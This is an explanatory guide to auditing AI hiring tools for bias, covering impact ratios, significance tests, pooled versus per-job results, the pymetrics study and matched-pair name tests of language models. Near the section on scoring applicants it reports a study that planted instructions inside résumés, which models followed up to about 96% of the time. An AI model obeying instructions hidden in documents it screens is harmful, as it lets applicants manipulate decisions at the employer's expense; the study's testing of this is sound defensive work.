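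Brookings advises auditors not to assume that the company is acting in good faith. The Northeastern researchers did assume good faith, but they also watched an employee build and release a model to confirm that the process matched the code they had read. With a language model, the auditor can rerun a random sample of past applications from the logs and compare the new scores with the recorded ones. Some variation is normal, but large differences would suggest that the company supplied a different model or prompt for the audit.

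If recruiters see the tool's scores and then choose whom to interview, an audit of the scores alone will miss any gap between groups that the recruiters add or remove. The auditor should therefore get both the tool's output and the recruiters' decisions for the same applicants.

An employer that rents its tool needs matching terms in its contract with the vendor, because its auditor can't inspect logs that the vendor refuses to hand over. It should also secure the right to leave without penalty if the tool fails the audit. Otherwise it may have to keep paying for a tool that the audit found to be biased until the contract ends.

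### Why a vendor's pooled audit may not describe one employer

Many vendors offer an audit that combines the results of all their clients. Suppose a vendor has two clients. At a warehouse, 900 men and 900 women apply, and the tool passes 72% of each group. At a law firm, 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool passes 50% of the men and 30% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.6. In the combined data, the tool passes 69.8% of men and 67.8% of women. The vendor therefore correctly reports a ratio of 0.97, but the law firm can learn almost nothing from it about its own applicants.

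The law firm may also have written its own criteria or set a higher threshold, and then the pooled audit tested a different configuration from the one the firm uses. A pooled audit is still useful because its sample is larger, but the employer should ask for the results broken down by type of job and by anonymized client. Brookings suggests that auditors sample separately from different types of models or jobs, which would have made the law firm's problem much easier to see.

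### Confidentiality and the fear of creating evidence

Cathy O'Neil, the founder of ORCAA, told The Markup that companies' lawyers worry about losing "plausible deniability" if an audit finds a problem the company can't fix. She said this was the most common reason companies didn't hire her.

The worry is reasonable, but not knowing about a gap in selection rates protects an employer less than it might expect. Under the traditional reading of Title VII, a disparate impact claim doesn't depend on whether the employer knew about the gap. Once a lawsuit begins, the applicant's expert can usually get the employer's records and calculate the same rates an audit would have shown.

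A US employer can ask its lawyers to commission the audit. Attorney-client privilege generally protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, which may include an auditor's report to the lawyer. Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, such as who applied and what score each person received, and copying a lawyer on an ordinary business report doesn't make the report privileged. An employer normally can't show a court the favourable parts of an audit while keeping the rest secret, so it has to choose between keeping the audit confidential and using it as evidence of care. California's regulations expressly allow such evidence.

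A workable compromise is for the employer to test privately with a lawyer's help, fix the problems, and then commission a second audit of the final configuration for publication. The published audit is misleading if the employer audits the same configuration several times and publishes only the best result. To prevent that, the employer can announce the public audit and its measures before the work starts and commit to publishing the results, whatever they are.

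The auditor can still keep some things confidential. Applicants' personal data should stay private, and publishing the full prompt could help people write résumés that exploit it. In the pymetrics audit, the researchers worked on a virtual computer supplied by the company, and the non-disclosure terms covered the company's code, data and internal manuals but not the findings. Chowdhury told The Markup that she had turned down audits when companies demanded to review her report before its release. An employer that wants others to believe its audit can let the auditor publish without prior approval, and ask only for a chance to correct factual errors and remove personal data.

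## Measuring differences in outcomes between groups

Once the contract has fixed the configuration, the cutoff and the groups, an auditor can do the basic calculation of a bias audit in a few minutes. It takes more care to decide which applicants to count together and how seriously to take the resulting gap.

### The impact ratio and the z-test

Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen applicants for a finance job. The tool passes 250 of 500 applicants in group A and 105 of 300 in group B, so the selection rates are 50% and 35%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For group B it is 35 divided by 50, or 0.70, which is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

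The ratio would also be 0.70 if the tool had passed 10 of 20 people in one group and 7 of 20 in the other, and a gap that small in absolute numbers could easily be luck. Auditors usually check for luck with a two-proportion z-test:

z = (a − b) / √[p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n)]

Here m and n are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined, 355 of 800, or 44.4%. The bottom of the fraction is the standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if the tool passed both groups at the same underlying rate. For the finance job it is 3.6 percentage points. The actual gap of 15 points is about 4.1 times as large, so z is 4.1. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction, because chance would produce a gap that large only about 5% of the time. Chance would produce a gap at least as large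 as this one less than once in 10,000 times.

Agencies and courts have combined the two measures in different ways. The Uniform Guidelines (EEOC, 2024) generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but such a ratio may not count if the numbers are small and the gap isn't statistically significant. A narrower gap may also be evidence of adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

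With enough applicants, even a tiny gap becomes statistically significant. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), more than 98% of black police officers and more than 99% of white officers passed a hair drug test, an impact ratio close to 1. A federal appeals court still held that the black officers had shown a disparate impact and didn't have to prove practical significance. An auditor should report the ratio, the z-score and the number of applicants, because a lawyer may need any of them.

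### When the numbers are small

Suppose a job attracts only 60 applicants, and the tool passes 20 of 40 in group A and 6 of 20 in group B. The ratio is 0.60, worse than for the finance job, but z is only about 1.5. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. Given the margin of error, the true gap could be anywhere from a 5-point advantage for group B to a 45-point disadvantage. The tool might be treating the groups equally or rejecting group B at a much higher rate, and the sample is too small to tell which. An auditor who reports only "no significant difference" would therefore give the employer false reassurance.

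The four-fifths rule also raises many false alarms in samples of this size. If the tool's underlying pass rate were 50% for both groups, group B's ratio would still fall below 0.8 about one time in five. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* calculated such errors for a range of pass rates and concluded that the rule often flags practices that don't discriminate and misses many that do. The rule and significance tests sometimes give different results in court cases. In a dispute over promotions in Houston, the selection process as a whole broke the four-fifths rule, but the gap was not statistically significant in any of the tests, according to DCI Consulting's *Adverse Impact Analyses in Bazile V. City of Houston*.

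The agencies that wrote the Guidelines added a check for very small numbers, which DCI Consulting's *Minuscule Shortfalls* quotes. The agencies generally shouldn't act if selecting one different person would give the disadvantaged group the higher selection rate. If an employer hires two of ten men and one of ten women, the impact ratio is 0.5, but hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the difference. The exception doesn't cover the 60-applicant job, because group B would still have the lower rate after one such swap.

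An employer can calculate in advance how many applicants it needs to detect a gap in pass rates between two groups. If the true rates are 50% and 40%, which is exactly on the four-fifths line, it needs about 390 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the tool passes only about the top tenth of applicants, and the true rates are 10% and 8%, it needs about 3,200 in each group. The ratio is the same, but a gap of two percentage points is much harder to distinguish from chance.

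Few employers have that many applicants for one job. The Guidelines let them use evidence from a longer period, or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. An auditor can also compare the groups within each of several jobs that had few applicants, then combine the results. In the 60-applicant job, group B made up a third of the applicants and would have received 8.7 of the 26 passes if both groups had passed at the same rate. It received 6, a shortfall of 2.7. That job alone could not establish a gap, but ten jobs with the same results would have a total shortfall of 27 and a combined z of about 4.6, which is very strong evidence of one.

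### How pooling can hide a gap

Combining all applicants into one total is much riskier. Suppose the employer with the finance job also uses the tool to hire warehouse workers.

| Job | Group A passes | Group B passes | Lower impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.83, for A | 4.5 |
| Finance | 250 of 500 (50%) | 105 of 300 (35%) | 0.70, for B | 4.1 |
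| Both together | 750 of 1,500 (50%) | 705 of 1,300 (54%) | 0.92, for A | 2.2 |

The gaps in the two jobs run in opposite directions, so they partly cancel in the pooled ratio. At 0.92, that ratio would not cause concern, and if anything it makes group A look disadvantaged. But a group B applicant for the finance job gains nothing from the high pass rate in the warehouse. The shortfalls would partly cancel too, so an auditor should list the results for each job before combining any of them.

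Employers can also pool results across the stages of hiring. If the tool favours group A and the interviewers then favour group B, the final hires may look balanced. Under the Guidelines, agencies usually don't examine each stage if the whole process shows no adverse impact. But in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result doesn't defeat a claim by people rejected at an earlier stage. An employer that screens with a language model therefore needs separate figures for the screening stage.

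### Tools that give scores

When a tool scores applicants, New York's impact ratio uses a scoring rate instead of a selection rate. The scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the example of a tool that scores "culture fit". In its example, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the impact ratio for women is 0.82.

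The median may be far from the cutoff an employer uses. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) includes constructed cases in which two groups have the same median but one group's scores are more spread out. Suppose both groups' scores follow a bell curve centered on 50, with a standard deviation of 5 in group A and 15 in group B. Half of each group scores above the median, so New York's ratio is 1.0, which indicates parity. But if the employer sets its cutoff at 60, the tool passes about 25% of group B and 2% of group A.

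Real scores were less extreme. Filippi and colleagues, who worked for the company Holistic AI, obtained scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models and passed anyone who scored at least 50 out of 100. They compared groups by sex and by ethnicity for each model, which made 20 comparisons. In four of them, at least one group was on one side of the four-fifths line at the median and on the other side at the real cutoff. With one model, people of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cutoff. With another, Asian candidates had a ratio just under 0.80 at the median, but this was a false alarm because their ratio at the cutoff was 0.91. The two methods agreed in the other 16 comparisons, but this company's cutoff was in the middle of the scale, and an employer that interviews only the top 5% should expect more disagreement.

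Tied scores were common with GPT-4o. New York's rule counts only people who score above the median, so it leaves out everyone tied at the median. Two auditors who treat ties differently could publish different ratios from the same scores, so the audit report should state how the auditor handled ties.

### Pooled and separate results in 4.2 million applications

The study of pymetrics's game-based tests by Bommasani and colleagues shows how much pooling can matter. The researchers obtained 4,197,168 applications, all screened by pymetrics, that 3.4 million people had made between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information from the paper but couldn't veto the findings.

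Across all applications, pymetrics's models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of black applicants. The lowest ratio from these figures is 0.90, for black applicants. In the paper's other summary, which averages across positions, their ratio is 0.84. Every racial group's ratio is above 0.8 in both summaries, which agrees with the vendor's earlier analysis.

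The researchers then examined each position separately and counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. Of the 772 positions they could test for black applicants, 136 (17.6%) showed adverse impact.

Some of those 136 were probably false alarms. An auditor who tests 100 positions where no real gap exists will find a statistically significant difference in about five of them. The researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the flagged results. It sorts the results from smallest to largest by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. With 772 tests, it compares the smallest p-value with a limit of 0.05 divided by 772, the second with twice that limit, and so on. It then flags every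 result up to the last one whose p-value falls below its limit. After the correction, 82 of the 772 positions (10.6%) remained.

The corrected figure is better for describing the vendor as a whole, but the paper notes that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to enforcement. An applicant who sues over one position doesn't care how many others a researcher tested. An employer that screens for 40 jobs could use the uncorrected results to decide which jobs to investigate and the corrected ones to decide what to announce.

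The 82 positions were popular. They received 25.9% of black applicants' applications, and 30.7% of black applicants applied to at least one of them. Adverse impact against Asian applicants appeared in 5.3% of positions, which received 14.7% of Asian applicants' applications. If the models had recommended black and Asian applicants in those positions at the rate of the most-recommended group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward. Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, appearing against women in 1.75% of positions and against men in one position.

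Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, goes further than the paper in places. It gives the 26% as a share of black applicants, but the figure is a share of their applications. It also states that these tools "increase racial bias". The study didn't compare the tool's results with what recruiters would have done without it, so it can't show an increase.

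The paper has other limits that matter to an employer considering a language model. The models from pymetrics scored how people played games, and a model that reads résumés could do better or worse. Only 40% of applicants had stated their race. Many applicants lived outside the United States, where American racial categories may fit poorly and American employment law may not apply. The researchers also had no measure of job performance and didn't know how hiring managers had used the recommendations. The study is still strong evidence that an employer can learn little about any one position from a vendor's pooled ratio, because the arithmetic behind that finding applies to any kind of tool.

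### The same people rejected everywhere

Group ratios can't show whether the same individuals are rejected repeatedly, so Bommasani and colleagues measured that separately. Of the people who applied to four positions that pymetrics screened, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each decision had been independent, with the average chance of rejection, the figure would have been roughly 3% or 4%. Among people who applied to ten positions, the figure was 4%, compared with far less than 1% if the decisions had been independent. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the 4% is about 20 people, but the pattern held for every number of applications.

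Some repetition was built into the system, because pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days and used 42 of its models for positions at more than one company. To find out whether people rejected for one position could succeed elsewhere, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Even the least successful person would have been recommended by 52 of them. But under a more realistic pattern of applications, a person needed about 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

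The paper contrasts this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US firms, and the rate of complete rejection was about what independent decisions would produce. The contrast is limited evidence against pymetrics because the experimenters designed their résumés to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so separate recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. Without a measure of ability, the study can't distinguish this agreement from shared mistakes.

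*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) studied the same question with ten open language models from different developers. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented candidates for a job. A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the rival. The models excluded 5.6% of candidates before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, and 17.3% after it. Models choosing at random would have excluded about 1%.

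Much of the increase came from models becoming better at matching skills and experience to the job, and employers want that kind of agreement. But exclusion also varied by group, from 12.2% to 21.7%, and averaged 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. The models were fairly small, and the candidates had short profiles instead of full résumés, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to commercial tools. Still, the study suggests that buying from different vendors may not protect applicants much if the underlying models agree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that somewhat more applicants were rejected by every firm when firms all used one company's models, or all used the latest ones, than when they chose models at random.

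Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that more people end up without work when firms share a hiring algorithm. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be jobless whether or not the firms share an algorithm. When they do share one, the runner-up at the first firm becomes the top candidate at the second. They also argue that bias in a single shared algorithm may be easier to find and fix than bias spread across many.

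They are right that the total number of people without work stays the same if the number of jobs is fixed, so the 10% figure should not be read as unemployment. But over several rounds of hiring, a shared ranking would tend to leave out the same ten people each time, while varied rankings would tend to leave out different people. Long unemployment does more damage than a short spell, so this seems a real harm even if the total never changes.

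### Groups defined by two traits

Comparisons by race and by sex can both look acceptable while a group defined by the two together does badly. Suppose a tool passes these numbers out of 100 applicants in each group:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30 | 60 | 45% |
| White | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Both | 45% | 50% | |

The impact ratio is 0.90 both for women and for black applicants. For black women it is 30 divided by 60, or 0.50. In the pymetrics data, only 8.5% of the positions tested showed adverse impact against black women, but those positions received 44% of black women's applications.

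Finer groups are also smaller, which makes the highest rate unreliable, and every other group's ratio depends on that rate. In New York's "culture fit" example, 168 applicants fall into 14 groups by race and sex. The highest scoring rate is 75%, which is the rate for both the 16 Hispanic men and the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. If one more of those four men had scored a little higher, the top rate would have been 100%, and every other group's ratio would have fallen by a quarter. Three of the 12 Asian women scored above the median, which gives them the lowest ratio, 0.33. The difference between their rate and the Hispanic men's has a z of about 2.6, which would be significant in a single test but not after correction for the 13 comparisons in the table.

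Auditors can compare each small group with everyone else combined, as well as with the group with the best outcomes. They should still publish the numbers for groups too small to test, so that others can later combine them across years or employers.

### Applicants who don't state their race or sex

Suppose another 400 people applied for the finance job without stating their group, and the tool passed 200 of them. Group B's impact ratio of 0.70 leaves them out. The ratio would be 0.87 if all 400 belonged to group B, and still 0.70 if they all belonged to group A. In the most extreme cases, the true ratio could be as low as 0.33, or group B's pass rate could be well above group A's. These extremes are unlikely, but an auditor who reports 0.70 without mentioning the 400 makes the figure look more precise than it is.

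An auditor can at least check whether applicants who didn't answer demographic questions pass at about the same rate as those who did. A large difference would suggest that the applicants who answered aren't typical. A similar rate is mildly reassuring, but the mix of groups could still differ. Estimating race from names and addresses, as many lenders do, fills the gaps but introduces new errors.

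Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact, because they couldn't count affected applicants who hadn't stated their race and couldn't test positions where too few applicants had. They are probably right about the number of people affected. But the percentage of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low, since nobody knows whether adverse impact was more or less common in the untested positions than in the tested ones.

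Collecting more answers in the first place is better. An employer can ask the questions on a separate form, explain that neither the tool nor the recruiters will see the answers, and use the answers only in totals. Under the Guidelines, agencies may infer that a hiring process has an adverse impact if the employer has kept no data on its selection rates and employs fewer people from a group than the labour market would suggest.

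### Why the measures of fairness conflict

The impact ratio compares selection rates, which an auditor can calculate without knowing who would have done the job well. With that knowledge, the auditor could also compare error rates, meaning the share of qualified people the tool rejects and the share of unqualified people it passes. Calibration, a third measure, requires that among people with a given score, the same share in every group turn out to be qualified.

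A tool generally can't satisfy all three measures if the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of qualified applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A are qualified, compared with 30 of 100 in group B, and the tool passes 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified applicants in group A. The table shows the results if the employer requires each measure in turn for group B.

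| | Group A | Group B, same error rates | Group B, same selection rate | Group B, a pass means the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people passed | 40 of 50 | 24 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Unqualified people passed | 10 of 50 | 14 of 70 | 20 of 70 | 6 of 70 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% | 50% | 30% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Share of passes who are qualified | 80% | 63% | 60% | 80% |

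If the tool has the same error rates in both groups, it breaks the four-fifths rule, and a pass is less reliable evidence that someone is qualified in group B. To equalise the selection rates, the tool has to pass 50 people in group B, only 30 of whom can be qualified. At least 20 of the 70 unqualified people then pass, or 29%, compared with 20% in group A. If a pass is equally reliable in both groups, the impact ratio falls to 0.60.

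A better prompt can't remove the conflict between the first two measures. If the error rates are equal, the gap in selection rates is the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the two pass rates:

(0.50 − 0.30) × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.12

That product is zero only if the base rates are the same or the tool is useless because it passes qualified and unqualified people equally often. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves the general result that, when base rates differ, no useful score can exactly satisfy any two of the three measures unless it predicts perfectly.

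Researchers studying educational and employment tests found this conflict between fairness measures in the 1960s and 1970s. It became widely known in 2016, when ProPublica reported that COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, had unequal error rates across groups, and its developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores were calibrated. Both claims were correct. Because the groups in the data reoffended at different rates, no imperfect score could have been calibrated and also had equal error rates.

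The conflict is often smaller in practice than the theorem suggests. If the base rates were 50% and 45%, equal error rates would leave selection rates only three percentage points apart, with an impact ratio of 0.94. Smola and Smola also prove that if the groups' data differ at all, passing any finite list of fairness tests still leaves some other test that the groups fail. But that test may concern a difference that no applicant would care about.

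An employer still has to choose which measure matters most. For a first screen, the natural choice is to make wrongful rejections equally common across groups, because a later interview can catch an unqualified applicant who passed the screen but can't recover a qualified one who was rejected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar suggestion for screening tests that lead to a second look. It also notes that setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise the error rates, but US employers are not allowed to use separate cutoffs by race or sex.

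The base rates may be wrong. If "qualified" means that past recruiters interviewed the person, and those recruiters favoured group A, then part of the difference in base rates comes from their bias. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. The groups then appeared to be at parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from an audit study instead. An employer that defends a low impact ratio by pointing to base rates should be able to explain who decided which applicants were qualified.

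### Cause, validity and individual treatment

A low ratio isn't enough to identify its cause. Suppose the tool passes 50% of group A and 150 of 300 applicants in group B. The employer then runs a recruiting drive that brings in 200 more applicants from group B, many with less experience, and 40 of them pass. Group B's selection rate falls to 38% and its ratio from 1.0 to 0.76, although the tool hasn't changed and 40 more people from the group have passed. The Guidelines allow for this problem. Without that allowance, the four-fifths rule would reward employers for discouraging applicants who might not pass.

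The cause of the group differences in the pymetrics data is unknown. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026) quotes Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, as saying that the paper contains "no causal evidence". She guesses that the games picked up behaviour that differs between racial groups, and suggests that the employees on whom pymetrics trained its models may not have been very diverse. To test such an explanation, an auditor would have to change one thing, such as the training examples or a single criterion in a prompt, and score the same applicants again.

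A ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool chooses people who can do the job. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants past the screen and track how they do. This takes recruiters some time, but it would provide the outcomes needed to compare error rates.

Groups can have equal selection rates even when a model treats individuals unfairly, as Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out. A model might mark down ten applicants in group B because of their names and mark up ten others in the same group because of the school they attended. The group's selection rate and impact ratio would stay the same. To find the applicants marked down for their names, an auditor needs a matched-pair test, which changes only the name on a résumé.

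## Testing the model with matched cases

In a matched-pair test, an employer gives a model two applications that differ only in a cue to a protected trait, such as the applicant's name, and compares the answers. The employer can do this before the model has scored any real applicants, when there are no selection rates to compare. If the answers differ consistently, the cue must be the reason, because nothing else changed. The test is therefore good at detecting disparate treatment, but it can miss adverse impact entirely.

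Economists first used the method on human employers, as in the 2004 experiment with names on résumés. It is even better suited to language models, because a tester can submit the same résumé under a hundred names. A recruiter would become suspicious after receiving it twice, but a model normally handles each request with no record of the previous one.

### Steps of the test

The employer first collects résumés like those it expects to receive. Invented résumés avoid privacy problems, but they tend to be tidier than real ones, so the parser may handle them better. The collection should include many résumés from borderline candidates, because a model will probably accept an outstanding candidate and reject a very weak one whatever name is on the résumé.

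The employer then makes two copies of each résumé, changes one cue, such as the name, in one of them, and sends each copy separately through the complete system it plans to use, with the same parser, job description, prompt, model version and settings. It should also send some copies through twice unchanged. Many models answer the same request differently on different runs, so a tester can't attribute differences to the cue if they appear just as often between identical copies.

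Finally, the employer compares the two answers within each pair. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) made 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively black one. They prompted the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

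GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of the pairs. It passed only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the black-named candidate in 443. The gap in pass rates is the difference between those two numbers divided by the total number of pairs, or 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such an uneven split:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

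Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation here.

### How many pairs are enough

The number of pairs an employer needs depends on the size of the gap it wants to detect and on the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the two copies get different decisions:

pairs ≈ 7.85 × flip rate / gap²

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% significance level. If the decision flips in 4% of pairs and the employer wants to detect a gap of one percentage point, it needs 7.85 × 0.04 / 0.01², or about 3,100 pairs. It would then expect about 125 flips, with 78 favouring one group and 47 the other. Detecting a gap of half a point would take four times as many pairs.

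Comparing unrelated applicants would require far more cases. If the tool passes about half of all applicants, an auditor would need roughly 39,000 in each group to detect the same one-point gap, because differences in ability between applicants add much more noise. Testing 3,100 pairs takes 6,200 requests, which would cost between $5 and $130 at the prices Anzenberg and colleagues reported.

Small tests can rarely detect gaps of this size. In 100 pairs the employer would expect only four flips, and even if all four favoured the same group, that would happen by chance one time in eight. A vendor that "found no bias" in 100 name swaps therefore has very little evidence that the model is unbiased.

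The employer can reuse a résumé with several pairs of names, but the results aren't fully independent, because changing the name may change the decision on the same borderline résumé again and again. Testing a thousand résumés with three pairs of names each is much better than testing 30 résumés with a hundred pairs each. Gao and colleagues used each job posting four times and allowed for the repetition in their margins of error.

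If the tool gives scores, the employer can measure the average difference within pairs and usually needs fewer pairs. If those differences have a standard deviation of 5 points on a 100-point scale, about 785 pairs would be enough to detect an average gap of half a point. But a half-point gap changes the outcome only for candidates close to the cutoff, so the employer should also count the pairs in which the outcome flips.

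### Names and other cues

Names are convenient because a tester can change them without altering anything else. But a name can also suggest age, social class or foreign birth. If a model marks down "Dorothy" but not "Jason", it may be responding to age as well as sex. Using many names averages out the peculiarities of each one. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of Japanese hiring, gave each résumé twelve male and twelve female names. Averaging doesn't help if most of the names chosen for one group also suggest a poorer background, so the tester has to match the lists for class and age as far as possible.

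Cues other than names can give different results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. The requests signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. Three separately compiled lists of names had almost identical effects, but dialect changed the answers quite differently. GPT-5.2's legal answers favoured black users with some cues and white users with others. The study tested advice rather than hiring, but an employer should still be wary of concluding from names alone that a model ignores race.

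Changing several cues at once also makes it hard to tell which one affected the result. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, for two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and had five mostly older models estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average. But the researchers had also used words such as "decisive" for the men and "empathetic" for the women.

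To separate the two, they crossed the names and the descriptions on 300 of the résumés and ran them through four of the models. When the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary by $911 to $1,208 in three models and had no clear effect in the fourth. When the prompt described a senior expert, they clearly raised the salary in only one model. The "male" descriptions raised the salary in every case. Both effects matter to an employer, but only the effect of the name, title and pronouns is evidence that the model responds to the applicant's stated sex. The effect of the descriptions could disadvantage anyone who writes less assertively about their work, which may affect women more on average.

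The cue also has to reach the model. If the employer's software deletes names before scoring, the model will receive identical copies of the résumé, and a test that varies only the name can't detect bias. The employer should instead vary details that the software leaves in, such as a college, a women's sports team or membership of a black engineers' society. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research on nine models in which the prose of résumés without identifying details still revealed applicants' demographic identity.

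### Scoring applicants alone or together

The test should use the same form of answer as the real tool. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) compared six forms, including pass-or-fail decisions, scores and rankings, on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. They added or removed qualifications and had 15 experts in the relevant fields check the results. Numerical scores generally reflected the changes better than pass-or-fail decisions did. When the models compared two résumés, the order of the résumés significantly affected which one won. The four models showed little or no bias based on names, including Indian surnames associated with protected castes.

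Adding and removing qualifications is a useful check in any matched test, because a model that ignores names might also ignore degrees and experience, and a name test alone would make it look fair. Roy and colleagues also planted instructions to the model inside résumés. The models followed about 96% of them under the weakest set-up and fewer than 6% when the prompt clearly separated the résumé from the employer's instructions.

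In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to rate applicants, accept or reject them, and rank them in groups of four. Their 40,726 requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 preplanned comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Shortlisting rates for black and white candidates differed by 0.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

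Being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a place in the ranking, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect in the study. An employer that always lists candidates alphabetically would give that small advantage to people whose names come early in the alphabet. The employer can avoid this by shuffling the order, both in the test and in real use.

To check that their analysis could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps of known size to some of the rankings. The analysis recovered the large gaps well but could not reliably detect those as small as the effects in dispute. One follow-up also nearly misled them because the black names happened to be on weaker applications. Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but the gap fell to 0.01 when they compared the same applications. Auditors who test only a sample of their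 cases should therefore keep both versions of each case in the sample.

### Why the direction of bias changes between studies

The early experiments gave conflicting results. In 2023 Alex Tamkin and co-authors varied the applicant's traits across 70 kinds of decision, and Vohra and Ravikiran summarise the result as favouritism towards women and minorities. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested models that match résumés to job descriptions and found that these often ranked white-associated names higher. The same year, Johann Gaebler and co-authors had models assess applicants for teaching jobs. Later papers describe their result as favouritism, as "moderate" disparities or as no significant difference.

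Gao and colleagues tested 14 models with the same cases and the same prompt, so differences between their results come from the models. In this table, a positive number means the model favoured white or male names, and a negative number means it favoured black or female names.

| Model | White minus black pass rate, percentage points | Male minus female pass rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
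| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Only GPT-3.5 favoured white names, by about as much as employers did in a large US field experiment. Every model from 2024 or later favoured black names or showed no significant gap. The largest racial gap, 3.01 points in favour of black names, came from a small Llama model that Meta released in 2024. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers trying to make models less discriminatory first overcorrected and then got closer to neutral.

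That explanation is plausible, but only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, and Tamkin's experiment found a preference for minorities in the same year. It is safer to conclude that the direction of the bias depends on the model than that a whole generation shared the same bias. The models also received short structured profiles with only the employer, title, location and date of each job, so a tool given a full résumé and job description might behave differently.

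The result also depends on which decision the model is asked to make. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, on 120 résumés. On average, women were 14% more likely to get the job than otherwise identical men, but most of the models offered women less pay. The overall pay gap was under three cents per dollar. A test of hiring alone would have shown a bias against men and missed the bias against women in pay.

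Gerszberg and colleagues also tried two changes to the prompt, one asking the model to be fair and consider diversity and the other asking it to give reasons. Neither reduced bias consistently, and asking for reasons cut the hiring rate by 15% to 40%. An employer that starts asking for reasons after the test may therefore end up with a much stricter tool than the one it tested.

### Adding the employer's own context

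Most of these experiments used short, generic prompts. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with similar tests and an instruction against bias. They found gaps of less than two percentage points in four open-weight models, which anyone can download. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When they used Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of black candidates.

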